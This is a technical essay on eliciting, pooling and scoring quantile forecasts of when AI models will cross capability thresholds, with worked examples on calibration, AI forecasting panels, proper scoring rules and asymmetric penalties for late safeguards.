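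An online form can easily reject quantiles that are out of order. It shouldn't sort them automatically, because if an evaluator has entered values that rise and then fall like a bell curve, sorting them produces a meaningless answer that looks valid. If the quantiles are in reverse order, reversing them probably gives the intended answer, but the evaluator should confirm this. Restating the answer in a sentence catches more mistakes: "You think there is a 5% chance of a crossing before 1 March and a 5% chance that it comes after 1 December next year. Is that right?"

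Some errors are visible only when you compare answers to different questions. A model that meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber attacks should already meet the High threshold, so every quantile for the Critical date must be at least as late as the same quantile for the High date.

AI evaluators also need a check that their probabilities for mutually exclusive answers add up to 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up models' confidence in four such answers and found that the average total was always above 100%. It ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answer appeared as the model's own, and from about 135% to 243% when it appeared as the user's. An AI evaluator asked about one bin at a time may give similar totals.

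Scaling the bins down to total 100% makes the answer coherent but not necessarily accurate. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested asking language models for several estimates and a weight for each. Asking for the weights raised three kinds of error by 2 to 4 percentage points. Using the weights instead of a simple average of the same estimates changed the errors by less than 0.1 points, so the increase came from asking for the weights rather than from using them.

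### Weighting evaluators by their record

Even after careful questioning, some evaluators are much better calibrated than others. Roger Cooke's classical model, first published in 1991, measures each evaluator's calibration and gives the better ones more weight. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Experts give quantiles, usually at 5%, 50% and 95%, for the questions of interest and for calibration questions from their field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know.

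Three quantiles create four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Call these expected shares $p_i$ and the observed shares over $n$ questions $s_i$. The model calculates

$$2n\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

and finds the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a value at least this large by chance, using the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. That probability is the expert's statistical accuracy.

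Suppose two evaluators each answer ten calibration questions. The first evaluator's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives a statistical accuracy of about 0.83. The second evaluator's contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers fall outside the 90% range. Many of the experiments found miss rates at least that high, but the second evaluator's statistical accuracy is about 0.002.

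The model then multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness, which measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a uniform spread over the plausible range. The weights are these products, scaled to add up to one. Even if the second evaluator were twice as informative as the first, their weight would be under half a percent. Many analysts also give no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below 5%. Narrow ranges therefore help only experts whose ranges are about as reliable as the others'.

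Rongen and colleagues, including Cooke himself, applied five measures of accuracy to 49 past studies with 530 experts. By four of the five, weighting experts by performance gave better-calibrated results than weighting them equally. The exception was the continuous ranked probability score, which they think overlooks important biases. The studies averaged only about 12 calibration questions each, so the chi-square figures are approximate.

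They also removed two of the five quantiles from some experts' answers and tried to reconstruct them from the other three, but neither of their two methods worked well. If a developer's decision depends on the 10% quantile, the questioner should ask for it directly instead of interpolating it from the 5% and 50% quantiles.

For AI thresholds, calibration questions are hard to find. One source is benchmark results that the evaluator hasn't seen. Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked for an estimate based on the other agents' rates. An institute could do the same with its unpublished results. It could also ask what the next released model will score on a given test. Questions about past dates are closer to the real task. For example, an institute could ask how many months passed between the first model to score 20% on an obscure benchmark and the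 first to score 60%.

All of these have weaknesses. A developer's employee may already know the result, and an AI evaluator may have seen it in training. Ten questions about the same new model are far from independent. Good calibration on benchmark scores may not carry over to crossing dates, which depend on training plans and testing schedules as well as the model's ability.

### Panels of AI models

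Because human panels are slow and expensive, researchers have tried replacing them with AI models. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, proposed a Delphi panel made up only of models, partly so that outsiders could reproduce the estimates. Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly, using one model to play several experts with different backgrounds. Each simulated expert gives an estimate and a written reason, another instance summarises the arguments without attributing them, and the experts then revise their estimates.

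Panels of five estimated the hidden benchmark results well. For the two strongest models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimated and actual success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for a guess based on the average of the remaining results. The test used only one round, so it cannot show whether the revision helps.

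The panels' stated ranges were much worse than their estimates, containing the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The panels had not attached a fixed probability to these ranges, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading them as calibrated intervals. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen. Threshold crossings are usually like this, because a new model has to do something no earlier model could. The panels differed most from human experts on long-range extrapolations and open-ended counts.

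### How often AI models' ranges contain the truth

Other researchers have measured hit rates for ranges with a stated probability. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave 11 models a tool for searching older news articles and 1,000 forecasting questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for statistics about health, personality and jobs. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested smaller and older models on order-of-magnitude puzzles, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania.

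| Test | Stated probability | Share of ranges that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5% (worst model) to 79.1% (best) |
| Hobor and colleagues | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | About 65% on average |

Forecasting is the closest of the three tasks to predicting a crossing, and the best model missed about twice as often as it should have on that task. The much lower coverage in Hobor and colleagues' test may be partly due to their wording. They asked for a "95% confidence interval" around a survey percentage, which a model could take to mean only the survey's sampling error. Asking "What value do you think there is only a 5% chance of exceeding?" avoids that reading.

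Asking a model for more confidence doesn't reliably produce wider ranges. Epstein and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the true value 63%, 59% and 64% of the time when they asked for 90%, 95% and 99% confidence. They suggest that a model behaves as if it has access to only part of its own belief at a time and treats that part as the whole. Someone who asks such a model for a 1% quantile may get something closer to a 20% quantile.

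More effort does not reliably help either. Hobor and colleagues found that longer reasoning did not consistently improve calibration, and that web search made some accurate models worse. In *QuantSightBench*, greater reasoning effort improved hit rates for some models but not for GPT-5.1, which did best at medium effort. Newer models did better than the same company's older ones, so the gap may be closing. But *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models are most overconfident on hard tasks, and forecasting a threshold crossing is hard. In Renda, Ross and colleagues' *OpenEstimate* (2025), models' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, and their estimates were about as informative as five samples from the data.

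Models that do well on yes-or-no questions may still give poor quantiles. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), models gave five quantiles for quantities in simulated worlds. More capable models did worse at long horizons because of errors in the upper tail, even though they did better on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds. ForecastBench, the test on which the best models approach superforecasters, uses only yes-or-no questions, so it would not detect this failure.

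Statistical correction works better than more reasoning. Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction, which measures how far the true answers to past questions fell from the estimates and widens new ranges accordingly. Suppose an AI evaluator's best guess is 10 months and its 80% range is 8 to 12, a width of 4. If 80% of true answers to past questions lay within 1.5 widths of the best guess, the corrected range extends 6 months either side of 10, from 4 to 16 months. In their test, this brought most hit rates, the share of ranges that contained the true answer, close to 95%.

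The correction assumes that the new question resembles the old ones, so errors on questions about health statistics are a poor guide to how much to widen the range for a crossing date. It also corrects only the total hit rate. Crossings could still fall before a corrected 80% range 18% of the time and after it 2% of the time, so a developer who relies on the 10% quantile should correct the early end separately.

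### Pooling

Suppose evaluator A thinks a crossing is equally likely at any moment in the next 10 months, and B thinks it is equally likely at any moment between months 10 and 30. A's 10% quantile is 1 month and B's is 12 months. Their average is 6.5 months.

The developer could instead average their probabilities. For any date in the first 10 months, A's probability of an earlier crossing is $t/10$ and B's is zero, so the average is

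$$F(t) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{t}{10} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \frac{t}{20}.$$

This reaches 10% at 2 months.

| Quantile | A | B | Average of quantiles | From averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 12 | 6.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 5 | 20 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 28 | 18.5 | 26 |

If a developer needs four months to build safeguards, A puts the chance that a model crosses the threshold before they are ready at 40%. Averaging the evaluators' probabilities gives 20%, but averaging their quantiles gives zero, because the pooled distribution then runs from month 5 to month 20.

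Averaging probabilities is the right choice when the evaluators hold rival views of how the world works and the developer can't tell who is right. A might believe that a new training method will succeed and B that it will fail. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of an early crossing is half of A's figure, and neither view supports a compromise between them.

Averaging quantiles is more defensible when the evaluators have similar evidence and differ mainly because of noise in their judgment. Suppose one evaluator's belief is uniform over months 0 to 10 and the other's is uniform over months 6 to 16, so each has an 80% range eight months wide. Averaging the quantiles keeps that width and gives a range of months 4 to 12, while averaging the probabilities widens it to months 2 to 14. Some widening helps if both evaluators are overconfident, as the experiments suggest, but if both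 are well calibrated, the wider range contains the truth more than 80% of the time and is less useful than it could be.

When two evaluators' beliefs don't overlap at all, as with A and B, they have reason to talk before their estimates are pooled, because they may have interpreted the threshold differently. If they still disagree, averaging their probabilities is safer than averaging their quantiles for a developer who fears a late warning. Averaging probabilities also works when an evaluator thinks the crossing may never happen. If B put the chance of that at 15%, B would have no finite 90% quantile to average.

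The same calculation can use weights from Cooke's model. If A's record gave A a weight of only 20%, averaging the probabilities would put the 10% quantile at 5 months. Extra copies of an AI model should not add weight. If ten simulated experts built on one model all shared B's belief and one human held A's, weighting all eleven equally would move the pooled 10% quantile from 2 months to 10.2 months. The ten would probably share the same mistakes, so the developer should first combine their estimates into one, then pool it with the human's as one evaluator's estimate.

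## Scoring quantile estimates

When a threshold question resolves, the institute that asked it can score each evaluator by comparing their quantiles with the crossing date. Over many questions, the scores show whose estimates deserve more weight. The scoring rule also affects the estimates themselves, because an evaluator who knows the rule can work out which answer is likely to score best. If that answer differs from what the evaluator believes, they have an incentive to report misleading dates.

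### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Lower numbers are usually better, so the score is a penalty. A rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for a software package, gives the formal definition. If an evaluator believes that the outcome $Y$ follows the distribution $G$, a proper rule $S$ satisfies

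$$\mathbb{E}\,S(G,Y) \le \mathbb{E}\,S(F,Y)$$

for every other forecast $F$ that the evaluator could submit. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score, so that the evaluator can't even tie by misreporting. All this assumes that evaluators care only about their expected score, which may not be true of someone who dislikes risk or is competing for a prize.

Some natural rules are not proper. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that today's model already meets a threshold. The institute counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability and the answer. The honest report of 30% has an expected penalty of $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, but a report of 0% has an expected penalty of only 0.30, so the evaluator does best by reporting no risk. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives this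 rule as an example of an improper one. Squaring the distance, which gives the Brier score, fixes the problem. The honest report then has an expected penalty of 0.21, while the expected penalty for reporting 0% is still 0.30.

The Brier score works for probabilities but fails if the institute fixes the probability and lets the evaluator choose the date. For the claim "there is a 10% chance of a crossing before date $q$", the Brier score (lower is better) is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ if the crossing comes before $q$ and $0.1^2 = 0.01$ if it doesn't. An honest 10% quantile scores 0.09 on average, but an evaluator who answers "yesterday" for a crossing that hasn't happened yet always scores 0.01. For a 90% quantile, answering "2500" works just as well. Kiefer (2016) shows in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles* that the best answer under such a rule is always at one end of the permitted range.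 *Evaluating quantile assessments*, by Jose and Winkler, makes the same objection to probability scores and studies a family of rules made for quantiles.

### The pinball loss

The standard penalty for a quantile is the pinball loss. If an evaluator reports the date $q$ as the quantile at probability $p$, and the crossing comes at $y$, the loss is

$$L_p(q,y)=\begin{cases} p\,(y-q) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\[2pt] (1-p)\,(q-y) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

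For a 10% quantile, the evaluator loses 0.1 for each month between the reported date and the crossing if the crossing comes later, and 0.9 for each month if it comes earlier. These rates depend only on the quantile the institute asked for, not on how much an early or late warning would harm the developer.

To see why the honest report is best, imagine that the evaluator moves the report one day later. If the crossing comes after the new date, the report is now a day closer to it and the loss falls by $p$ times one day. If the crossing came before the old date, the report is now a day further away and the loss rises by $1-p$ times one day. The chance that the crossing falls within that single day is small enough to ignore. The evaluator believes that a crossing before $q$ has probability $F(q)$, so the expected change per day is

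$$(1-p)\,F(q) - p\,\bigl(1-F(q)\bigr) = F(q) - p.$$

Moving the report $q$ later lowers the expected loss while $F(q)$ is below $p$ and raises it once $F(q)$ is above $p$. The best report is therefore the date at which $F(q) = p$, which is by definition the $p$-quantile.

In the running example, where the crossing is equally likely at any moment in the next 20 months, the expected loss at the 10% level is

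$$\frac{0.9\,q^2 + 0.1\,(20-q)^2}{40}.$$

The honest report of 2 months has an expected loss of 0.90, compared with 0.925 for a report of 3 months and 1.125 for a report of 5 months. Even an honest evaluator has a positive expected loss, because nobody knows the date.

These differences are small compared with how much chance affects the score on any one question. An evaluator who always reports 3 months instead of 2 receives an average penalty less than 3% higher, and the institute would need more than 400 independent questions like this one to have a 95% chance of seeing the honest reports score better. If the evaluator reported 5 months, the institute would still need more than 50. A developer who needs four months to build safeguards would make a serious mistake by relying on the 5-month figure, yet a regulator with a dozen resolved questions could easily fail to detect the error from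 the scores.

At the 50% level, the two rates are equal and the pinball loss is half the distance between the report and the outcome. *Scoring rules in scoringutils* (Bosse, 2025) doubles the loss at every level, so the loss for a median is the distance itself. An institute that asks for a single date and scores it by distance is therefore asking for the median. If it squares the distance, it is asking for the mean, which can be much later. For the lognormal belief described earlier, with a median of ten months, the mean is nearly 14 months. An evaluator who reports the median but is scored by squared error will look like a worse forecaster than they are.

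Some features of a belief can't be scored alone. Brehmer (2017), in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*, gives the variance, a common measure of spread, as the best-known example. No scoring rule makes an honest variance the best report if the institute asks only for the variance, but some rules work if it also asks for the mean. Quantiles can be scored alone, and an institute can measure an evaluator's uncertainty by asking for two of them.

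### Scoring a range

The interval score is a penalty for a range. It adds the width of the range to a charge for outcomes outside it. If the range runs from $l$ to $u$ and should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

$$IS_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0).$$

For an 80% range, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so each month by which the crossing misses the range adds 10 to the score. The honest range in the running example is 2 to 18 months, and its width adds 16. There is a 10% chance that the crossing comes before month 2, in which case it misses the range by an average of one month, so early crossings add $0.1 \times 1 \times 10 = 1$. Late crossings add another 1, for an expected score of 18.

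| Range (months) | Chance that it contains the crossing | Width | Expected charge for earlier crossings | Expected charge for later crossings | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 18 (honest) | 80% | 16 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| 7 to 13 (overconfident) | 30% | 6 | 12.25 | 12.25 | 30.5 |
| 0 to 20 (evasive) | 100% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 to 21 (three months too late) | 75% | 16 | 6.25 | 0 | 22.25 |

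The interval score is the pinball loss in another form. If the crossing falls inside the 80% range, the 10% quantile loses $0.1(y-l)$ and the 90% quantile loses $0.1(u-y)$. Together they lose a tenth of the range's width, so multiplying by 10 gives the interval score. The same relation holds when the crossing falls outside the range:

$$IS_\alpha = \frac{2}{\alpha}\Bigl[L_{\alpha/2}(l,y) + L_{1-\alpha/2}(u,y)\Bigr].$$

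In the running example, each end of the range has an expected pinball loss of 0.90, so the expected interval score is $10 \times (0.90 + 0.90) = 18$. Since each expected pinball loss is lowest at the honest quantile, the expected interval score is lowest at the honest range.

The overconfident range of 7 to 13 months scores better than the honest one whenever the crossing comes between months 6 and 14. On a single question, this has a 40% chance of happening, and the overconfident forecaster will then look like the real expert. Over ten independent questions of the same kind, the chance that the overconfident ranges have the better average score falls below 3%. Overconfidence on this scale is much easier to detect than a 10% quantile that is one month too late.

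### Gaming the hit rate

An institute might instead reward evaluators for the right hit rate, which statisticians call coverage. Suppose it asks for 90% ranges on ten questions and favours evaluators whose ranges contain the truth nine times. An evaluator who knows nothing about AI could meet this target by giving nine infinite ranges and one that is almost certain to miss, such as a single minute in the year 2500.

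This strategy scores very badly under the interval score, because an infinite range receives an infinite penalty. Even if the form limits answers to the next 100 years, each of the nine wide ranges receives a penalty of 1,200 for its width alone.

Evaluators can also game the hit rate in ways that are harder to spot. Someone whose 80% ranges have contained the truth on six of eight questions could make the next two ranges very wide and bring the record to eight out of ten. Those two ranges wouldn't look absurd, but they would be useless for planning. Hit rates therefore become less trustworthy once an institute makes them a target. The hit rates that researchers measured for people and AI models are still good evidence of overconfidence, because the participants had no reason to aim for a particular hit rate.

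### Separating calibration from sharpness

A proper score reflects both calibration and sharpness, so a bad average could mean that the evaluator is miscalibrated or just doesn't know much. The parts of the interval score help distinguish the two. Bosse divides it into the width and the penalties for predicting too high and too low, which for a crossing date mean too late and too early. In the table, the overconfident evaluator has a small width term and large penalties for misses on both sides. The evaluator whose range is three months too late has miss penalties only for crossings before the range. For a calibrated evaluator who knows little, most of the score comes from width.

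The colleague from the first section has inside knowledge that supports an 80% range of only five months. If the colleague also thinks every moment within their window is equally likely, their expected score is about 5.6, compared with 18 for the honest evaluator in the running example. The difference of 12.4 is the value of the colleague's information. If the evaluator copies the colleague's narrow range and answers 7.5 to 12.5 months, the evaluator's expected score rises from 18 to about 33.1, so the institute would soon see the difference in the scores.

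The institute can also estimate how much of a bad score comes from poor calibration by correcting the old ranges and scoring them again. Widening the range of 7 to 13 months to 2 to 18 reduces the expected score from 30.5 to 18, so overconfidence accounted for 12.5 points of the original score. The other 18 points reflect what the evaluator doesn't know. When only a few questions have resolved, the correction that best fits past results will partly fit luck, so the institute should check it on questions it didn't use to choose the correction.

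### Scoring a whole distribution

The pinball loss tests only the quantiles that the institute asks for. If an evaluator gives a full distribution, the institute can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is twice the pinball loss averaged over all levels from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = 2\int_0^1 L_p(q_p,y)\,dp = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

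The right-hand side calculates the CRPS another way, by adding up Brier scores over all dates $x$. Each Brier score is for the forecast's probability that the crossing will have happened by $x$. In the running example, the expected CRPS is about 3.3 months. If an evaluator is certain of a single date, the CRPS is the distance between that date and the crossing.

The ranked probability score is for evaluators who put probabilities on date ranges instead of giving quantiles. It compares cumulative probabilities, so it accounts for how far a forecast was from the correct range. Suppose the ranges are "within 4 months", "4 to 8 months" and "8 to 12 months", and the crossing comes in the third. One evaluator was certain of the first range and another was certain of the second. The ordinary Brier score gives them the same penalty, although the second was closer. The ranked probability score gives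 the first a penalty of 2 and the second a penalty of 1.

Epidemic forecasters often submit several ranges and a median, which they can score with the weighted interval score. For $K$ ranges and a median $m$, Bosse gives the formula as

$$WIS = \frac{1}{K+0.5}\left(0.5\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,IS_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

The weighted interval score is the average of the doubled pinball losses for all the quantiles. With only an 80% range and a median, the running example has an expected score of $(0.5 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 18)/1.5 \approx 2.9$ months. As the forecaster adds more evenly spaced quantiles, the score approaches the CRPS, so it is practical for an institute that collects the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles now but may want more later.

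The logarithmic score uses only the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F,y) = -\ln f(y).$$

The evaluator in the running example gives every month in the window a density of 1/20, so the penalty is $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. The evaluator from the first section who was sure that the crossing would come between months 8 and 12 gets a smaller penalty of $\ln 4 \approx 1.4$ if that is right. If the crossing comes at month 13, the penalty is infinite, and the evaluator's average stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. Under the CRPS, the same miss scores 2.3, only slightly worse than the 2.1 for the evaluator with the 20-month window.

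The logarithmic score ignores the probabilities of things that didn't happen, which its supporters see as an advantage, but this means it gives no credit for near misses. If a model crosses the threshold in month 13, an evaluator who was sure of month 12 scores no better than one who was sure of month 40. A one-month error and a 27-month error are very different for a developer scheduling work on safeguards, which favours the pinball loss and related scores.

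The logarithmic score also needs a density, which quantiles don't provide. Suppose an evaluator's 90% quantile is 18 months and the crossing comes at month 19. The penalty is 3.0 if the analyst spreads the last 10% of probability evenly over months 18 to 20, but 6.0 if the analyst spreads it evenly over months 18 to 58. The evaluator's three quantiles fit both choices equally well, so the penalty depends on the analyst's guess.

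Forecasting sites that collect full distributions can avoid some of these problems. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site limits how narrow a forecast can be. If the outcome falls outside the question's range, the site scores the total probability the forecaster put there, as it would for a yes-or-no question.

### The S-score

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute score quantile forecasts with the S-score. *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a strictly proper rule based on the distance between each quantile and the outcome. In that study, 170 people each forecast 15 quantities, and each person's accuracy was measured by their average S-score. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) identifies the S-score as the pinball loss and notes that a perfect forecast scores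 0. Each quantile's score is therefore $L_p(q,y)$ as given above, apart from any constant multiplier.

S-scores are comparable only if the researchers asked for the same quantiles and combined the losses in the same way. The tournament in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* asked for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. An honest evaluator in the running example would have an average loss of about 2.1 across these three, but only 1.4 across the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, because the expected loss is smaller near the ends of the distribution. The evaluator knows the same amount in both cases. Zhu and colleagues calculated their S-scores from five quantiles, so those aren't comparable with the tournament's.

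A good S-score also reflects only the quantiles that were scored, so someone who does well on 25% and 75% quantiles may still be badly calibrated at 10%. A regulator deciding whose early warnings to trust should look at the loss for the 10% quantile separately, because the larger losses near the median can hide it in an average.

### Months or log-months

The pinball loss treats a month's error the same whether the crossing is expected next spring or in ten years. An institute that cares more about near dates can change this by applying any increasing function $g$ to both the report and the outcome:

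$$L_p^{\,g}(q,y)=\begin{cases} p\,\bigl(g(y)-g(q)\bigr) & \text{if } y \ge q,\\[2pt] (1-p)\,\bigl(g(q)-g(y)\bigr) & \text{if } y < q.\end{cases}$$

Kiefer gives a short proof that rules of this kind are proper. In the derivation above, the expected effect of moving the report later becomes $(F(q)-p)\,g'(q)$. Since $g'(q)$ is positive, the sign is the same as before, so the best report is still the honest quantile.

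The natural alternative to scoring in months is to score in the logarithm of months, which measures errors as ratios. Suppose an evaluator gives 10% quantiles of 8 months for one crossing and 44 months for another, and the crossings come in months 4 and 40. In months, both errors receive a penalty of $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$. In log-months, the penalties are $0.9\ln 2 \approx 0.62$ for the first and $0.9\ln 1.1 \approx 0.09$ for the second. The first penalty is about seven times as large, which suits a developer who could have used four more months to prepare in the first case but had years in the second.

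The scale also changes which misreports increase expected loss the most. In the running example, the honest 10% quantile is 2 months, and reporting 1 month or 3 months gives the same expected loss in months. In log-months, reporting 1 month increases expected loss about twice as much as reporting 3, because 1 is half the honest value and 3 is only one and a half times it.

The choice of scale can also decide which evaluator looks better. Suppose one crossing comes in month 4 and another in month 40. Evaluator C gave medians of 8 and 40 months, and evaluator D gave 4 and 46. C does better in months, with an average loss of 1 against D's 1.5. D does far better in log-months, with an average loss of about 0.03 against C's 0.17 or so. The logarithmic score avoids this problem because its rankings don't change with the scale, but it has the weaknesses described above.

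Before settling on a scale, the institute can check whether the choice affects the ranking. Each error spans the dates between the report and the crossing, and $g$ determines how much each date counts. If C has a lower average loss than D at every date, C ranks ahead on every increasing scale. If not, the ranking depends on which dates the institute cares about. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) develops this approach for comparing forecasters under all proper quantile scores at once.

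Scoring in log-months exaggerates the differences between crossings that come soon after the forecast. If an evaluator's 10% quantile was 2 months, the loss is about 3.7 for a crossing after one day and 0.62 for a crossing after one month. Nobody could build safeguards in time in either case, so a sixfold difference in the penalty makes little sense. Adding a few months to every date before taking the logarithm greatly reduces the difference.

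For the honest quantile to be the only best answer, $g$ has to keep rising, even if only slowly. If an institute that only cares about the next year counts all later dates as month 12, an evaluator whose median is 15 months can report 13, 200 or anything else past month 12 without getting a worse score. The CRPS has a similar version, which scoringrules describes as threshold-weighted. That version works well for a full distribution, because the institute still learns the probability of a crossing at each date within the year.

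The scale should also suit the way the institute pools estimates. *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs* proposes that a combined quantile should score better than a randomly chosen member's only when the members' quantiles lie on both sides of the outcome. In the pooling example, A's 10% quantile was 1 month and B's was 12, so averaging them gives a combined quantile of 6.5. If the crossing comes in month 20, A loses 1.9 and B loses 0.8, and their average loss of 1.35 equals the combined estimate's. If it comes in month 5, the members' average loss is 3.35 but the combined estimate still loses only 1.35, because the two errors partly cancel. To meet the same condition in log-months, the institute has to average the logarithms of the members' quantiles, which gives a combined quantile of about 3.5 months.

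### Comparing scores across questions

A question with a plausible range of ten years can produce losses many times larger than one with a range of ten months, and so dominate an evaluator's average. Evaluators who answered different questions also can't be ranked by their raw averages, because an excellent forecaster may have a larger loss on a hard question than a poor forecaster has on an easy one. Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, adjust for different units by dividing each error by the standard deviation of the quantity's past values. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, introduce a version of the CRPS that doesn't depend on the scale of the quantity.

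Each threshold is first crossed only once, so a crossing date has no past values, and the institute has to choose a divisor for each question in advance. It shouldn't use the spread of the evaluators' answers, because evaluators could then reduce their penalties by giving wider ranges. A forecast from people who aren't being scored would be safer.

Dividing the error by the outcome makes the scoring rule improper. Suppose an evaluator thinks the crossing is equally likely at any moment between months 10 and 30, so the median is 20 months. If the institute scores the error as a percentage of the actual date, the evaluator gets the best expected score by reporting 17.3 months. An error of a given size is a larger percentage of an early date than of a late one, so the evaluator has an incentive to report an earlier estimate.

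## Penalising late warnings more than false alarms

The pinball loss for a 10% quantile penalises an estimate that is a month too late nine times as heavily as one that is a month too early. The choice of quantile sets this ratio, so an institute still has to decide whether a developer needs the 5%, 10% or 30% quantile. That decision depends on how much harm a late warning does compared with a false alarm.

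If safeguards are ready too late, people can misuse or steal the model before anything is in place to prevent the harm that the threshold describes, and some of that harm could be permanent. Safeguards that are ready too early make the developer spend money sooner than it had to, and they may also delay a useful model or make it refuse a vaccine researcher's legitimate questions.

### The best date to be ready

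Suppose a developer plans to have its safeguards ready at date $r$. Each month that they are ready before the crossing costs $a$, and each month that they are late costs $b$. Putting off $r$ by a month saves $a$ if the crossing hasn't happened yet and costs $b$ if it has, so the expected cost changes by

$$b\,F(r) - a\,\bigl(1-F(r)\bigr)$$

per month. The best date is where this is zero:

$$F(r^*) = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

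If each month too late is penalised nine times as heavily as each month too early, $a/(a+b)$ is 10%, and the best date is the 10% quantile, which is 2 months in the running example. In the table, the penalty is 1 for each month too early and 9 for each month too late.

| Safeguards ready in month | Expected months too early | Expected months too late | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
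| 2 | 8.1 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| 8 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 18 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 25 |

A developer whose safeguards take four months to build can't be ready by month 2. Its expected penalty is 10 if it starts today and 18 if it waits four months. Aiming for the median is much worse than either.

The ratio of nine is a judgment, and people will disagree about it. The developer bears most of the loss from being early, while the public bears much of the loss from being late. A company that thinks mainly of its own losses might choose a ratio of three, which makes the best date the 25% quantile, or 5 months. A regulator worried about a pandemic might choose 99, which makes it the 1% quantile, or about six days. A moderate error in the ratio has a limited effect on expected loss. If the true ratio is nine and the developer plans for month 5, the expected loss rises from 9 to 11.25.

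The formula also assumes that each extra month of lateness adds the same penalty. A thief might copy an unprotected model in the first week, so any lateness could bring a large fixed penalty. If that penalty is 10 on the table's scale, the best date in the running example moves from 2 months to 1.

### Name the quantile

A developer can give late warnings more weight than false alarms by asking forecasters only for the quantile that matches its weighting, or by collecting several quantiles and choosing one when it makes a decision. Collecting several is better when the developer and its regulator weight the two errors differently, because each can take a different date from the same honest forecast.

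The institute should tell the evaluator which quantile it wants and use the matching score. Suppose it asks for a median but penalises late warnings nine times as heavily as early ones. An evaluator who sees a 10% chance of a crossing within 2 months and a 50% chance within 10 months then gets the best expected score by answering 2 months, and the institute mistakes a 10% chance for an even one. Blame from an employer or the public for late warnings can also push answers earlier, even if the scoring rule doesn't.

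### What a fine does to the answer

An institute might feel that the pinball loss is too lenient on late warnings and add a fixed fine $k$ whenever the crossing comes before the reported 10% quantile. Moving the report later now also increases the chance of a fine. If $f(q)$ is the probability density that the evaluator gives to date $q$, the expected penalty changes by

$$F(q) - 0.1 + k\,f(q)$$

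per month. In the running example, $F(q)$ is $q/20$ and $f(q)$ is $1/20$, so the best report is $q = 2-k$. With a fine of 1, the evaluator does best by reporting 1 month instead of 2. With a fine of 2, the best report is today.

The institute can't reliably undo this distortion, because its size depends on the belief that the institute is trying to discover. For the evaluator who is sure that the crossing will come between months 8 and 12, a fine of 1 moves the best report from 8.4 months to 8. The institute now has two dates that it calls 10% quantiles, but this evaluator sees no chance of a crossing before the reported date, while the other sees a 5% chance.

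Raising the monthly penalty is less harmful. If the institute doubles the penalty for each month by which the crossing precedes the report, from 0.9 to 1.8, the best report is the date at which $F(q) = 0.1/1.9$, or about 5.3%. That percentage is the same whatever the evaluator believes, so the institute can work out which quantile it has asked for, though asking for the 5% quantile directly would be simpler.

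A fixed harm from being late, such as the theft above, is a good reason for the developer to prepare earlier. The developer's decision should account for it, where everyone can see it. If the institute also includes it in the evaluator's score, the developer may subtract a month from a date that the evaluator has already moved earlier.

### Asymmetric scores that stay proper

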